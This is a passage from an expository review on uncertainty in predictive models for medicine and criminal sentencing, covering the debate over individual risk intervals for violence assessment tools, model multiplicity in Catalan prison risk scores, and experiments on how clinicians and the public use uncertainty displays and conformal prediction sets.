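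The clinical equivalent is a patient whose test results are each within the usual range but rare in combination. The ovarian study shows another change that distance may not reveal. Half of the patients in Rome had malignant tumours, compared with 37% in Leuven and 23% in Malmö. Two women with the same scan results could have different risks because of how patients come to each hospital, and the software might not flag either woman's record as unusual.

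### When a rough ranking is enough

Defenders of these estimates can accept most of this and still say that a warning doesn't have to be a precise measurement. Wizgall and colleagues judge methods by how they rank cases, partly because many uses need only the ranking. If a ward has time to recheck one patient in ten, it helps to choose those patients better than chance would. Despite their own results, Barreñada and colleagues similarly think that withholding predictions based on estimation uncertainty alone "may be a good start", for example by requiring an effective sample size of at least 10. A model that fails that test is already too uncertain, even without the sources of uncertainty that the test leaves out.

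Some evidence supports trusting the uncertainty estimates. Mucsányi and colleagues damaged ImageNet photographs increasingly severely until the model's accuracy fell below 25%. Almost all the methods still assigned higher uncertainty to wrong predictions nearly as well as before. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller photographs, the methods got worse at this as accuracy fell. The team suggests that ImageNet's far wider range of training images may explain the difference. If so, the ImageNet result may not hold for a hospital with only a few thousand records.

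There is also evidence that an imperfect epistemic estimate can be more useful than a single measure of total uncertainty. Toure and Stephens graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and set aside the most uncertain 20% for a specialist. Among the remaining eyes with serious disease, the software wrongly passed 40% as safe when they chose which photographs to set aside by total entropy, and 34% when they chose by epistemic uncertainty. Counting only epistemic uncertainty about the serious grades reduced this to 30%, which is still a high rate of missed disease. The best measure changed when they estimated the uncertainty with dropout instead, so a hospital would need to repeat the comparison on its own model.

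How useful a rough ranking is depends on what the doctor does when there is no warning. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients are of a kind absent from the model's training data, and that the model's epistemic estimate is higher for one of them than for an ordinary patient 80% of the time, as with the newborns. If the estimates in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a cut-off that flags 10% of ordinary patients will flag 98 of them and 9 of the 20 unfamiliar ones. A flagged patient is then about four times as likely as an average one to be unfamiliar, which may justify a quick second look. But the other 11 unfamiliar patients, more than half of the group, get no warning.

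Even a mediocre uncertainty estimate can be useful for flagging patients a doctor should check. A bar labelled "the model's ignorance" needs a better estimate, because doctors will read a short bar as a sign that the model had plenty of data on this kind of patient. Several of the uses proposed earlier also need the size of the uncertainty, not just a ranking. A doctor who wants to weigh ten patients she remembers against the model's prediction has to know whether that prediction rests on 10 cases or 1,000, and she can't learn this from a method that only ranks patients by uncertainty.

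## Whether a margin of error can be given for one defendant

Psychologists who assess violent offenders have argued about margins of error for individuals. In 2007, Hart, Michie and Cooke tried to calculate one for a single offender's risk. The margins were so wide that they questioned whether courts should use risk assessment tools for individuals at all.

Hart, Michie and Cooke examined two tools. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) sorts violent offenders into nine categories, using data its developers recorded on later violence among 618 people. Static-99 gives sexual offenders a score. In the fifth VRAG category, 41 of 116 people (35%) committed further violence. Hart, Michie and Cooke gave a 95% interval of 27% to 44% for the category as a group, and 3% to 91% for any individual in it. For people with a Static-99 score of 0, of whom 13% reoffended, the individual interval ran from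 about 0% to 84%. They concluded that the results for individuals were "virtually meaningless". *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) goes through the calculations in detail.

### How the range became so wide

Both kinds of interval come from a formula that Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of n people reoffend, the 95% interval for the true rate is

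(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

At an observed rate of 50%, the 95% Wilson interval is 50% plus or minus 98/√(n + 3.84) percentage points, where n is the number of people. With 100 people, the margin is 9.6 points, so the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. With 10,000 people, it runs from 49% to 51%. To get a range for an individual, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept the observed rate and set n to 1. This gives a margin of 44.5 points and an interval from 5.5% to 94.5%.

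Imrey and Dawid object that no real sample could produce this result, because half of one person would have to reoffend. A more basic problem is that setting n to 1 ignores the other 115 people in the fifth VRAG category, since n is the number of people whose outcomes produced the rate. The result therefore gives little information about the tool. If everyone in a category reoffended, the individual interval would run from 21% to 100%, however many people the category contained.

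Hart, Michie and Cooke illustrated their method with a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Their interval was 74% to 76% for 10,000 games and 12% to 99% for a single game. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, uses the same game to argue against their method. Anyone who knows what is in the deck knows that the chance is exactly 75% in every game. The player is unsure only about which card will come up. That uncertainty is entirely aleatoric, but the formula makes it look like doubt about the deck. The range of 3% to 91% has the same fault. It mixes uncertainty about one man's outcome with uncertainty about the rate in his category, and collecting more records can reduce only the uncertainty about the rate.

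A range for the outcome would be no more useful. As with Ben's return to hospital, a 95% range must include both outcomes whenever the man's risk is between 5% and 95%. Any parole board would want a tool that correctly sorted people into a group with a 10% risk and a group with a 90% risk, but the range would be the same for everyone in both groups.

### The replies

Some of these objections appeared within months. Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*, argued that if a court knows only which category a man belongs to, he has no separate "individual risk" to estimate. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, admitted that their use of the formula had conceptual and statistical problems, but blamed the tools' developers for using methods that left no better option. They held to their conclusion, writing that if the margins for individuals weren't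 large, they were unknown or incalculable, and that a professional couldn't responsibly use the tools in either case.

In 2010, Cooke and Michie tried another method, fitting a logistic regression to records of 255 offenders, and again found individual intervals that covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Imrey and Dawid trace the width of these intervals to a formula for predicting quantities such as weight. People of the same height differ in weight, and the formula allows for that spread. A yes-or-no outcome has no comparable spread around the logit, so the extra width has no meaning.

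In 2013, Hart and Cooke built a tool from the records of 90 sexual offenders, 16 of whom had been investigated, charged or convicted for a further offence. This time they used a valid formula, but the intervals it produced described uncertainty about the reoffending rate among people with the same scores. The intervals were wide because 16 reoffenders are very few for a model with four predictors. Imrey and Dawid suggest rerunning the program with every record counted ten times. On the logit scale, this would cut the widths to about a third, which could not happen if the widths reflected something fixed about each individual.

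Cooke (2010), in *More prejudicial than probative?*, put the case to Scottish lawyers. Cooke preferred structured professional judgement, in which an assessor works through a set of risk factors and then reaches an overall view. But a rating of "high risk" is useful only if people with that rating reoffend more often than people rated "low risk", so it too implies a probability. Leaving out the number doesn't make that probability more precise. Imrey and Dawid point out that a court that insisted on a narrow interval for each person's own risk would have to give up every method of assessment, including clinical judgement.

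### What remains of each side

The critics were right about the arithmetic, but part of the original worry is still valid. Imrey and Dawid themselves say that ordinary follow-up data cannot provide an interval for one person's own risk. They compare two imaginary populations, one in which everybody has a 60% risk of reoffending and one in which 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If researchers follow two people chosen at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. Following more people doesn't help, because the two populations always produce the same pattern of results when each person has only one outcome.

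Repeated outcomes would distinguish the two populations. If researchers could observe each person over five similar periods, everyone in the population with fixed outcomes would reoffend in all five or in none, but only about 9% of people in the other population would. Researchers can make such repeated observations of migraines or epileptic seizures, but a court can't release a defendant five times to measure his risk.

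Some people do go through the courts repeatedly, though. In *Closer than they appear*, Lum, Dunson and Johndrow (2022) analysed Kentucky court data that followed people over time. They found that people in the same risk group varied widely in their chance of missing a court date, and that the differences between the groups' averages were small compared with the uncertainty about any one person. This supports Hart, Michie and Cooke's suspicion better than their own intervals did. However, such an analysis can estimate personal differences only from people with several cases, and it has to assume something about how their risk changes between cases.

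Imrey and Dawid distinguish a defendant's *individual* risk from the *individualised* risk, which is the rate among people who share the defendant's recorded characteristics. A tool estimates the individualised risk, and researchers can put a valid margin of error around it. Phrases such as "her risk" blur the difference, because the figure comes from other people's outcomes. In a separate survey, Dawid concludes that nobody has an entirely satisfactory way to get from group frequencies to an individual's risk.

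A group rate can still guide a decision about one person. Mossman recasts the VRAG figures as nine jars of pennies, with two sisters betting on where each penny drawn was minted. In the fourth jar, 19 of 111 draws produced a penny from the Denver mint. A ticket that pays $1 if the next penny is from Denver is worth about 17 cents, even though neither sister can predict where that penny was minted. One sister also knows that the share of Denver pennies changes steadily from jar to jar. She would gladly pay 17 cents, because the other jars suggest that the fourth jar's true share is a little higher.

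### A margin around a legal threshold

A group's margin of error can matter a great deal when the law sets a threshold. Mossman and Sellke explain that if the whole interval is on one side of the threshold, knowing the true rate would probably not change the decision. If the threshold is inside the interval, the decision may be wrong, but they would still use the single estimate, as Howard would.

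Some American states can keep sexual offenders confined after their sentences end if a further offence is likely, which some courts take to mean a risk above 50%. Elwood has proposed a rule more favourable to the offender, under which the risk would have to exceed 50% by more than its margin of error. Duggan and Sarkar (2026) describe this rule in their review of psychiatric evidence, *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty*. They think it would also meet the 1993 *Daubert* ruling's requirement that American judges consider a scientific method's known error rate.

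The VRAG figures show how much such a rule would depend on the choice of statistical method. In the seventh category, 41 of 74 people (55%) were violent again. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 44% to 66%, so a man in this category would go free if the law applied Elwood's rule to general violence. But Imrey and Dawid also fitted a logistic regression to all nine categories, which assumes that the logit rises by the same amount from each category to the next. Because every category then contributes to the estimate, the interval for the seventh narrows to 53% to 67%, and the same man would remain confined. Both calculations are correct, but the regression gets its extra precision from the assumed trend, so a court would have to decide whether to accept that assumption before it could apply the rule.

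### Disagreement between equally good models

Researchers now often approach this question by checking whether other models, about as accurate as the one in use, would give the same defendant a different prediction. Such disagreement is called *predictive multiplicity*. Checking for it avoids the mistake of 2007 because uncertainty about the defendant's outcome cannot by itself make two models disagree. It also doesn't require knowing his unique personal risk.

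A common measure is *self-consistency*, which Cooper, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024). It is the probability that two models, trained in the same way on different samples of equal size, put a person on the same side of the decision threshold. For a fixed set of K models, r of which rate the person high-risk, it is

self-consistency = 1 − r(K − r) / (K(K − 1)/2).

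The fraction is the share of pairs of models that disagree. If ten models split nine to one, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so self-consistency is 80%. If they split five to five, it is 44%. At a threshold of 50%, Anna's three estimates are all on the same side, so her self-consistency is 100%. Ben's is 33%, because only his 70% and 90% estimates are on the same side. At a threshold of 59%, Anna's would also be 33%, although her estimates span only four percentage points. A low value therefore shows that the classification depends on the choice of model, but the estimates may differ only slightly and fall on either side of the threshold.

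Much of the early evidence came from public records of American defendants with COMPAS scores. Marx, Calmon and Ustun used these records in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), as did Cooper's team later. Both teams found that models with similar accuracy could give conflicting predictions for a substantial share of people. They ran their experiments on benchmark data and required little of the competing models except accuracy.

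### Seventy-eight models for Catalan prisons

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied the question for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons use. They assembled records of 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as were used to train the current model. They labelled a release as reoffending if the person committed a crime within five years and returned to prison for it. Experts from Catalonia's justice department helped turn the legal rules into a program to label the records.

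The competing models are simple scoring systems. Each gives whole-number points for some of RisCanvi's 43 predictors, such as education or conflicts with other inmates, and rates a person high-risk if the total passes a threshold. No model can give a lower score for a worse record, so progress in prison never raises an inmate's score. A solver first searched from ten random starting points for the most accurate model. Then, among models whose error was at most one percentage point higher, it searched for those that treated groups most equally by age, sex and nationality. Singh and Castillo kept the best 78 of these.

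They tested the models on the 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two models chosen at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The points the models gave for particular predictors varied a lot, so the agreement didn't come from near-identical formulas. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the threshold. Still, for around 30% of those released, or some 560 people, the rating depended on which of the 78 models the prison service chose. The average self-consistency in this group was about 70%, which is what a split of 64 models to 14 would give.

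Singh and Castillo also proved how low agreement could be. Two models can disagree about a yes-or-no prediction only if one of them is wrong, so agreement is lowest when different models make their mistakes about different people. For 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate of a typical model here, average agreement could be as low as 54%. The observed 91% is much higher because the models make mostly the same mistakes. With a 35% error rate, two models would both be wrong about roughly 30% of people and disagree about only 9%. A defence lawyer who learned that all the models agreed about a client would know that the choice of model didn't affect the prediction, but would know little about whether the prediction was right.

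The share of people with a unanimous rating is also probably too high. Adding models to the set can only lower that share or leave it unchanged, and all 78 models use the same kind of equation, the same list of predictors and the same prison system's records. In the ovarian tumour study, changing such things accounted for most of the disagreement. Singh and Castillo note that they haven't ruled out an equally good model that would change a given person's rating. Their extra requirements for the models may also explain why they found more agreement than the COMPAS studies did.

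### Giving each inmate the lowest score

Singh and Castillo propose handling the contested cases by calculating all 78 scores and giving each inmate the lowest. An inmate would then be rated high-risk only if every model rated him high-risk. Their proposal is based on the legal principle of *favor rei*, which resolves doubt in favour of the accused. They describe the policy as a built-in appeal. An inmate who could show that an equally valid model rated him low-risk would have a good argument for a lower rating. Inmates can't see the models or build their own, so the policy gives them the lower rating automatically.

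The table compares the policy with the current RisCanvi model and with the solver's most accurate models, averaged over the ten starting points. The numbers of people are approximate and assume that 29% of the 1,881 reoffended.

| | Reoffenders missed | Others wrongly rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi | 84.3% (459 people) | 5.2% (69 people) |
| One new model | 17.0% (93 people) | 43.0% (574 people) |
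| Lowest of 78 scores | 31.1% (170 people) | 27.8% (371 people) |

Compared with a single new model, the policy misses about 77 more reoffenders but wrongly rates about 203 fewer people high-risk. It is the better choice if missing one reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly rating one person high-risk. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it is, partly because the outcome covers everything from theft to murder. The 77 missed reoffenders also aren't extra crimes caused by the policy, because everyone in the test had left prison anyway and a high rating might only have delayed some releases.

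The policy is stricter than the present system. RisCanvi now rates about 8% of these people high-risk, and the policy would rate about 40% high-risk. It would identify many more of the reoffenders, but it would also wrongly rate about 300 more people high-risk. Even among those whom all 78 models rated high-risk, only about half returned to prison. The policy removes doubt about which model to use, but it doesn't remove the aleatoric uncertainty.

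Part of the policy's advantage over a single model may have little to do with disagreement between models. Accuracy averaged over reoffenders and others was 70.0% for a single new model and 70.6% under the policy, so the policy mostly exchanges one type of error for the other. Raising a single model's threshold would do the same, and there was good reason to raise it because reoffenders were overrepresented in the training data. For the most recent years of that data, only people who had already reoffended had a known outcome, so reoffenders made up about 55% of the training records but only 29% of the test group. A model trained on such records tends to rate too many people high-risk, and taking the lowest score partly corrects this. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the missing records help to explain the policy's success. They compared the policy with averaging the models, choosing one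 at random and taking the highest score. A comparison with a single model at a higher threshold would show how much the other 77 models contribute.

The policy also treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Suppose two inmates have the same three estimates as Anna and Ben, and the threshold is 50%. The policy gives the inmate like Ben 20% and a low-risk rating, and the one like Anna 58% and a high-risk rating, although the best estimate for both is 60%. A decision analyst would call this inconsistent, because the two are equally likely to reoffend. A lawyer might defend it by saying that the state has made its case against only one of them. That defence depends on the purpose of the decision, and Singh and Castillo recommend the policy only for punitive uses. In a hospital, taking the lowest of several risks could deny treatment to the patients whose estimates vary most.

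Somebody would also have to fix the set of models in advance, because the lowest score can fall but never rise as the set grows. If 5% of all equally good models would rate an inmate low-risk, a random set of 10 has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 78 has a 98% chance. The prison service could therefore make the policy stricter or more lenient by changing the number of models or how much accuracy it was willing to give up. With a fixed set, progress in prison can never raise an inmate's lowest score. If the set were replaced between two assessments, that score could rise despite his progress, because the new models might give less weight to the things he has improved.

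The prison service would then have to decide whether a court should see only the lowest score or all 78. The full set would show the uncertainty more accurately, but a prosecutor could quote the highest score from it. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors in Catalonia did something similar, opposing release by quoting high RisCanvi scores that prison staff had already lowered.

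## What clinicians and other users do when shown uncertainty

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) draws on examples from fields including forensics, climate science and military intelligence to rank nine ways of expressing epistemic uncertainty by how much detail they give. From most to least detailed, they are a full probability distribution, a summary such as a 95% interval, a rounded range, a category with a fixed definition, a loose phrase such as "very likely", a list of possibilities, a statement that some uncertainty exists, no mention of uncertainty, and an outright denial of it. A QRISK result that gives someone a 12.3% risk of a heart attack or stroke is an example of no mention, because the percentage alone gives no indication of epistemic uncertainty.

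Here is how five displays might look for Anna and Ben.

| Display | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 60% | 60% |
| Interval | 58% to 62% | 20% to 90% |
| Plot of the distribution | One narrow peak near 60% | Separate peaks at 20%, 70% and 90% |
| Set of outcomes | Returns, stays well | Returns, stays well |
| Verbal category | "Probably returns" | "Unsure" |

The interval and the verbal category distinguish the two patients, but only the plot shows that no version of the model gives Ben a prediction between 20% and 70%.

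All these displays describe Ben's outcome or his risk. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish this direct uncertainty from doubts about the quality of the evidence. In court, an expert might say how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect, and the defence might ask whether somebody contaminated the sample. In Ben's case, the doctor might ask whether the hospital that supplied the training records treats patients like him. A designer would usually have to put such doubts into words. Combining them with the risk in one scale can mislead people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer places processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence that each causes cancer is equally convincing. The category does not reflect the size of the danger, and van der Bles and colleagues report that it has caused considerable public confusion.

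### A tool that can answer "unsure"

"The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complained in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (Van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that can report that it is unsure. The model, trained on 446 patients from a trial in Europe and Israel, predicts whether people with a first episode of psychosis will be in remission after 4 or 10 weeks of treatment. Dropout sampling estimates its epistemic uncertainty, and a set of rules combines this with the predicted probability to choose one of seven labels. Remission and no remission can each be labelled "definite", "probable" or "unsure", and the seventh label is "unsure" alone. If the model is uncertain enough, the rules can lower a predicted 100% chance of remission to 60%.

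When any of the "unsure" labels appears, the team suggests that the psychiatrist ignore the prediction and ask a colleague or find out more about the patient. The model was weak when it used only information from the start of treatment. Given one patient who was in remission at four weeks and one who wasn't, it gave the first a higher chance of remission only 62% to 66% of the time. But in five of the six situations tested, the team could use the model's confidence to pick out about half the patients and predict their outcomes with more than 80% accuracy.

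The labels don't show whether a prediction is uncertain because the odds are close to even or because versions of the model disagree, so the psychiatrist can't tell whether a second opinion on the same record is likely to help. The reported accuracy also covers only the model's predictions. It would take an experiment with people to find out whether psychiatrists make better decisions with the labels.

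### Confidence shown to members of the public

Many of the larger experiments have used people recruited online, who are cheaper and easier to find than doctors. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reported that confidence scores helped people to trust a model more when it was likely to be right, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. They suggested that accuracy may also depend on whether people have enough additional knowledge to correct the model's errors.

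Users can match their trust to a model's reliability and still make less accurate decisions than if they had always followed it. Suppose a model marks half its predictions as certain and half as uncertain, and is right about 90% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second. Someone who always follows it will be right 75% of the time. Someone who follows only the certain predictions and decides the other cases alone will be right 80% of the time if their own judgement is 70% accurate in those cases, but only 72.5% of the time if it is 55% accurate.

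In the first of two experiments in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), 445 people read short descriptions of strangers and made a yes-or-no judgement about each, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some had no help, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Those who saw the uncertainty made more accurate decisions than those who saw the prediction alone, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. The second experiment compared several ways of showing the uncertainty, and people performed similarly with all of them.

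Uncertainty estimates can help people even when they know nothing that the model doesn't. People often reject correct predictions, so a sign that the model is nearly certain can persuade them to accept its answer. But the sign has to be accurate. Marusich and colleagues estimated uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each description and recording how much the model's probability varied between them. Before showing the estimates to anyone, they used the true answers, which no hospital would have, to check that the estimates separated right predictions from wrong ones. They write that the procedure would be "reckless and naive" without those answers. Their experiments show that good uncertainty estimates can help people, but an estimate like the prostate cancer ensemble's, which was highest for the men whose outcomes were easiest to predict, could have the opposite effect.

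The participants also practised on eight cases and learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could work out when to trust the model. A doctor who sends Ben home may not learn for a year whether he came back, and may never connect the outcome with what was on the screen.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction gives a list of plausible answers, called a conformal set, instead of a percentage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested these sets on 450 members of the public. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three likeliest answers, and a third saw a conformal set. Both kinds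 of list contained the right answer about equally often, and neither showed which answer the model favoured.

People shown conformal sets were the most accurate in all three tasks. The table gives the improvement as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Sets compared with no help (d) | Sets compared with three answers (d) |
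|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The improvement was greatest when the set contained a single answer. As with Marusich's participants, much of the benefit seems to have come from learning when the model's uncertainty was low. Large sets helped less, and the examples that produced them were also the ones people found hardest without help, so in these tasks people had little to add where the model was weakest.

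In the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people using the sets. In the emotion task, people using the sets were right 59% of the time and would have done better to accept the model's first choice, which the sets didn't reveal. In the object task, people were more accurate than the model even without help. But for some objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to do worse with the sets than without them. Doctors using sets from a medical model could likewise make worse decisions about the kinds of patients the model handles badly.

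A similar experiment gave a less favourable result. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to label photographs from about 1,000 categories. One group had no help, and the others saw the model's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set. With ordinary photographs, people were less accurate with the sets than with either of the other displays. The sets did better only when the team had distorted the photographs with effects such as blur, snow and frost.

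Cresswell's team compared sets with lists of three answers without probabilities, while Zhang's team compared them with lists of ten that included probabilities. Together, the results suggest that a set is better than a fixed-length list without probabilities, but accurate probabilities are better than a set. Distorting the photographs made the model's probabilities unreliable, while the sets grew longer and still usually contained the right answer. Length was also a bigger problem with so many categories. Even among undistorted photographs, about one in twenty produced a set of more than 100 labels. A family doctor choosing among hundreds of diagnoses might have the same problem, which wouldn't arise with three skin conditions.

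Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which display helped them. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to use their display again, and the amounts were roughly the same for all three displays.

Some researchers would go further and make people choose from the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this rule with letting people pick "Other" and give an answer outside the set. The 2,751 participants labelled photographs from 16 categories. People who had to stay within the set were consistently more accurate, even though they were certain to be wrong whenever it lacked the right answer. Presumably, those who were free to leave the set did so too often when it contained the right answer. The paper calls its participants "experts", but they were members of the public. On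 their own, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 85% for the model.

### What a set leaves out when the doctor knows more

Forcing people to choose from a model's list is much riskier when they have information the model lacks. In the earlier skin example, a model gave a patient 67% for eczema, 24% for psoriasis and 9% for ringworm, and the clinic's software listed only the first two. Suppose the doctor learns that the patient's cat has ringworm, and that having an infected cat is ten times as common among patients with ringworm as among patients with either of the other conditions. The odds change from 67 : 24 : 9 to 67 : 24 : 90. Ringworm is now the most likely diagnosis, at about 50%, but a doctor who must choose from the list can't select it.

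A set also makes it harder to combine the doctor's evidence with the model's. Suppose a second patient gets 45% for eczema, 45% for psoriasis and 10% for ringworm, which produces the same two-item list. The doctor then notices something in both patients that is twice as common with psoriasis as with eczema. For the first patient, the odds of eczema to psoriasis become 67 to 48, so eczema is still more likely. For the second, they become 45 to 90, so psoriasis is twice as likely. A doctor who sees only the lists can't do this calculation because they leave out the probabilities.

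Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set doesn't show how credible each of its members is, so someone who wants the best result on average has no single correct way to use it. Someone who instead wants to limit the worst outcome has a clearer rule to follow. They can treat every diagnosis in the set as possible and choose the action whose worst result is least bad. If the set contains psoriasis and melanoma, that usually means referring the patient for a test, however unlikely melanoma is.

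People use sets in different ways. Some participants who labelled photographs chose an answer first and then checked whether the set contained it, while others used the set to narrow the options before looking closely. In interviews that Hullman's team cites, clinicians described ruling out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous and identifying patients whose possible conditions were serious enough to keep them in hospital. Ruling out conditions is riskier because some sets omit the true one.

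A list can also include conditions that experts would dismiss. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared lists of possible classes for cervical cell samples with the labels several experts gave the same samples. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. A doctor who followed the cautious rule would have to act on those too, perhaps by ordering tests the experts would consider unnecessary.

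### Experiments with clinicians

The experiments that show uncertainty to medical professionals are much smaller. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score, and asked how far they agreed with the prediction. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with these in 12 of 30 responses.

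The study is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance, though the conclusion may be true. Nobody saw the predictions without scores, and the experts might have agreed with even more of the wrong ones if they had. Three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, so an expert who trusted the model in those cases was using the score as intended, and the fault was in the score. Even if all 30 responses were independent, a 95% interval for the rate of agreement would run from about 25% to 58%, and the estimate is less precise than that because the responses came from only five people.

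The experts then saw which parts of each image had contributed most to the uncertainty. This generally raised their confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty scores. For wrong predictions with low scores, the effect was mixed, and confidence rose in 4 of 15 responses. The same method may be more useful for deciding what to ask next. In a lung cancer example, it traced about half of the uncertainty about one man to the entry "smoker: yes", which a single score or a range around the risk would not have shown. An oncologist remarked that the yes-or-no answer was not enough and that the doctor had to know how much he smoked.

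*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* compared displays with and without uncertainty in a study of nine doctors. In 270 evaluations, the doctors assessed outlines that a model had drawn around diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could see the model's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, an effect size of 0.8. Junior doctors' trust rose more, from 2.8 to 3.7. The doctors also rated the outlines as better and spent 39 seconds on each evaluation instead of 45. These changes are benefits if the outlines were good or if the display drew attention to the bad parts. But the same figures would also result if the display only made the software look more careful and the doctors checked it less. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, members of the public did check less when they saw a confidence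 score for each step of an answer.

### How much a display could change

Larger studies have measured how clinicians respond to AI advice, which is what an uncertainty display would have to improve. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 800 assessments of possible throat disease before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 70% when the model was right and fell from 39% to 30% when it was wrong. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* measured the same behaviour in dermatologists.

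| | Throat study | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong, model right: changed to the right answer | 94 of 240 (39%) | 139 of 1,384 (10%) |
| Clinician right, model wrong: gave up the right answer | 24 of 102 (24%) | 82 of 569 (14%) |

Debates about these tools often focus on doctors who follow bad advice, but these clinicians more often lost out by rejecting good advice. In the throat study, they kept a wrong answer 146 times when the model had the right one, and gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one 24 times. For the dermatologists, the figures were 1,245 and 82. A display that only made them more cautious could prevent relatively few mistakes and might cause many more. To improve accuracy much, it would also have to persuade them to accept predictions that deserve confidence, as the single-answer sets did for members of the public. (Counting errors treats them all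 as equally serious, and a dangerous answer taken from a machine may matter more than a missed improvement.)

Doctors may respond less than the public does, though. The dermatology study compares its results with an earlier experiment in which a general audience assigned paintings to artistic periods. The dermatologists were better at resisting wrong advice but less willing to take correct advice. The study's possible explanations include their expertise, the higher stakes and their lower trust in the system. Large effects among people recruited online might therefore be smaller in a clinic. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in 10 of them. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing the software make a mistake.

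Unlike the public, doctors can also examine the patient, so they have a better chance of being right where the model is unsure, which is when a warning is most useful. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) draws on data from 227 radiologists, 33 of whom read each X-ray in four ways: with and without AI, and with and without the patient's history. Researchers could test whether an uncertainty display helps more when the doctor has the history by adding one to that design.

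### Trust, confidence and correct decisions

Measuring trust can lead to different conclusions than measuring decisions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely. Doctors' average trust was 4.95 for a familiar scoring rule and 4.65 for an AI tool that came with figures on its performance, yet greater agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust. A survey of trust alone would have suggested that doctors relied less on the AI. All the AI's recommendations were correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether lower trust would have made doctors less likely to follow a wrong one.

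In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians used a tool that showed how a patient's risk had changed over time and which factors mattered most. They became more confident in their diagnoses and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and tested the tool's reasoning, while junior clinicians relied on it to organise their own thinking. If an uncertainty display raised confidence in a similar way, a hospital that surveyed its staff might wrongly conclude that their decisions had improved.

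Accuracy is also a limited measure. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor looking at a photograph of a skin condition that is probably psoriasis but could be melanoma. Missing a melanoma is so much worse than ordering an unnecessary test that the doctor may be right to act as if it were melanoma. An experiment that counted correct diagnoses would treat this as an error, so a display that prompted such caution would appear to make doctors' decisions worse. Researchers could avoid this by valuing each decision by its consequences, like the units of benefit in the hospital's follow-up programme, and comparing the average value with and without the display.

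## Whether it helps to say which kind of uncertainty it is

Most of the displays in these experiments gave uncertainty as a single quantity. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, consider this a barrier to using AI in clinics, because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. They want doctors to manage the risk and accept that patients vary when the outcome itself is uncertain, but to collect more data, consult an expert or decide without the software when the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. For example, if a coloured map marks the parts of a scan where a model has low confidence, a doctor may think a marked area is medically difficult when the model was just trained on too few similar scans.

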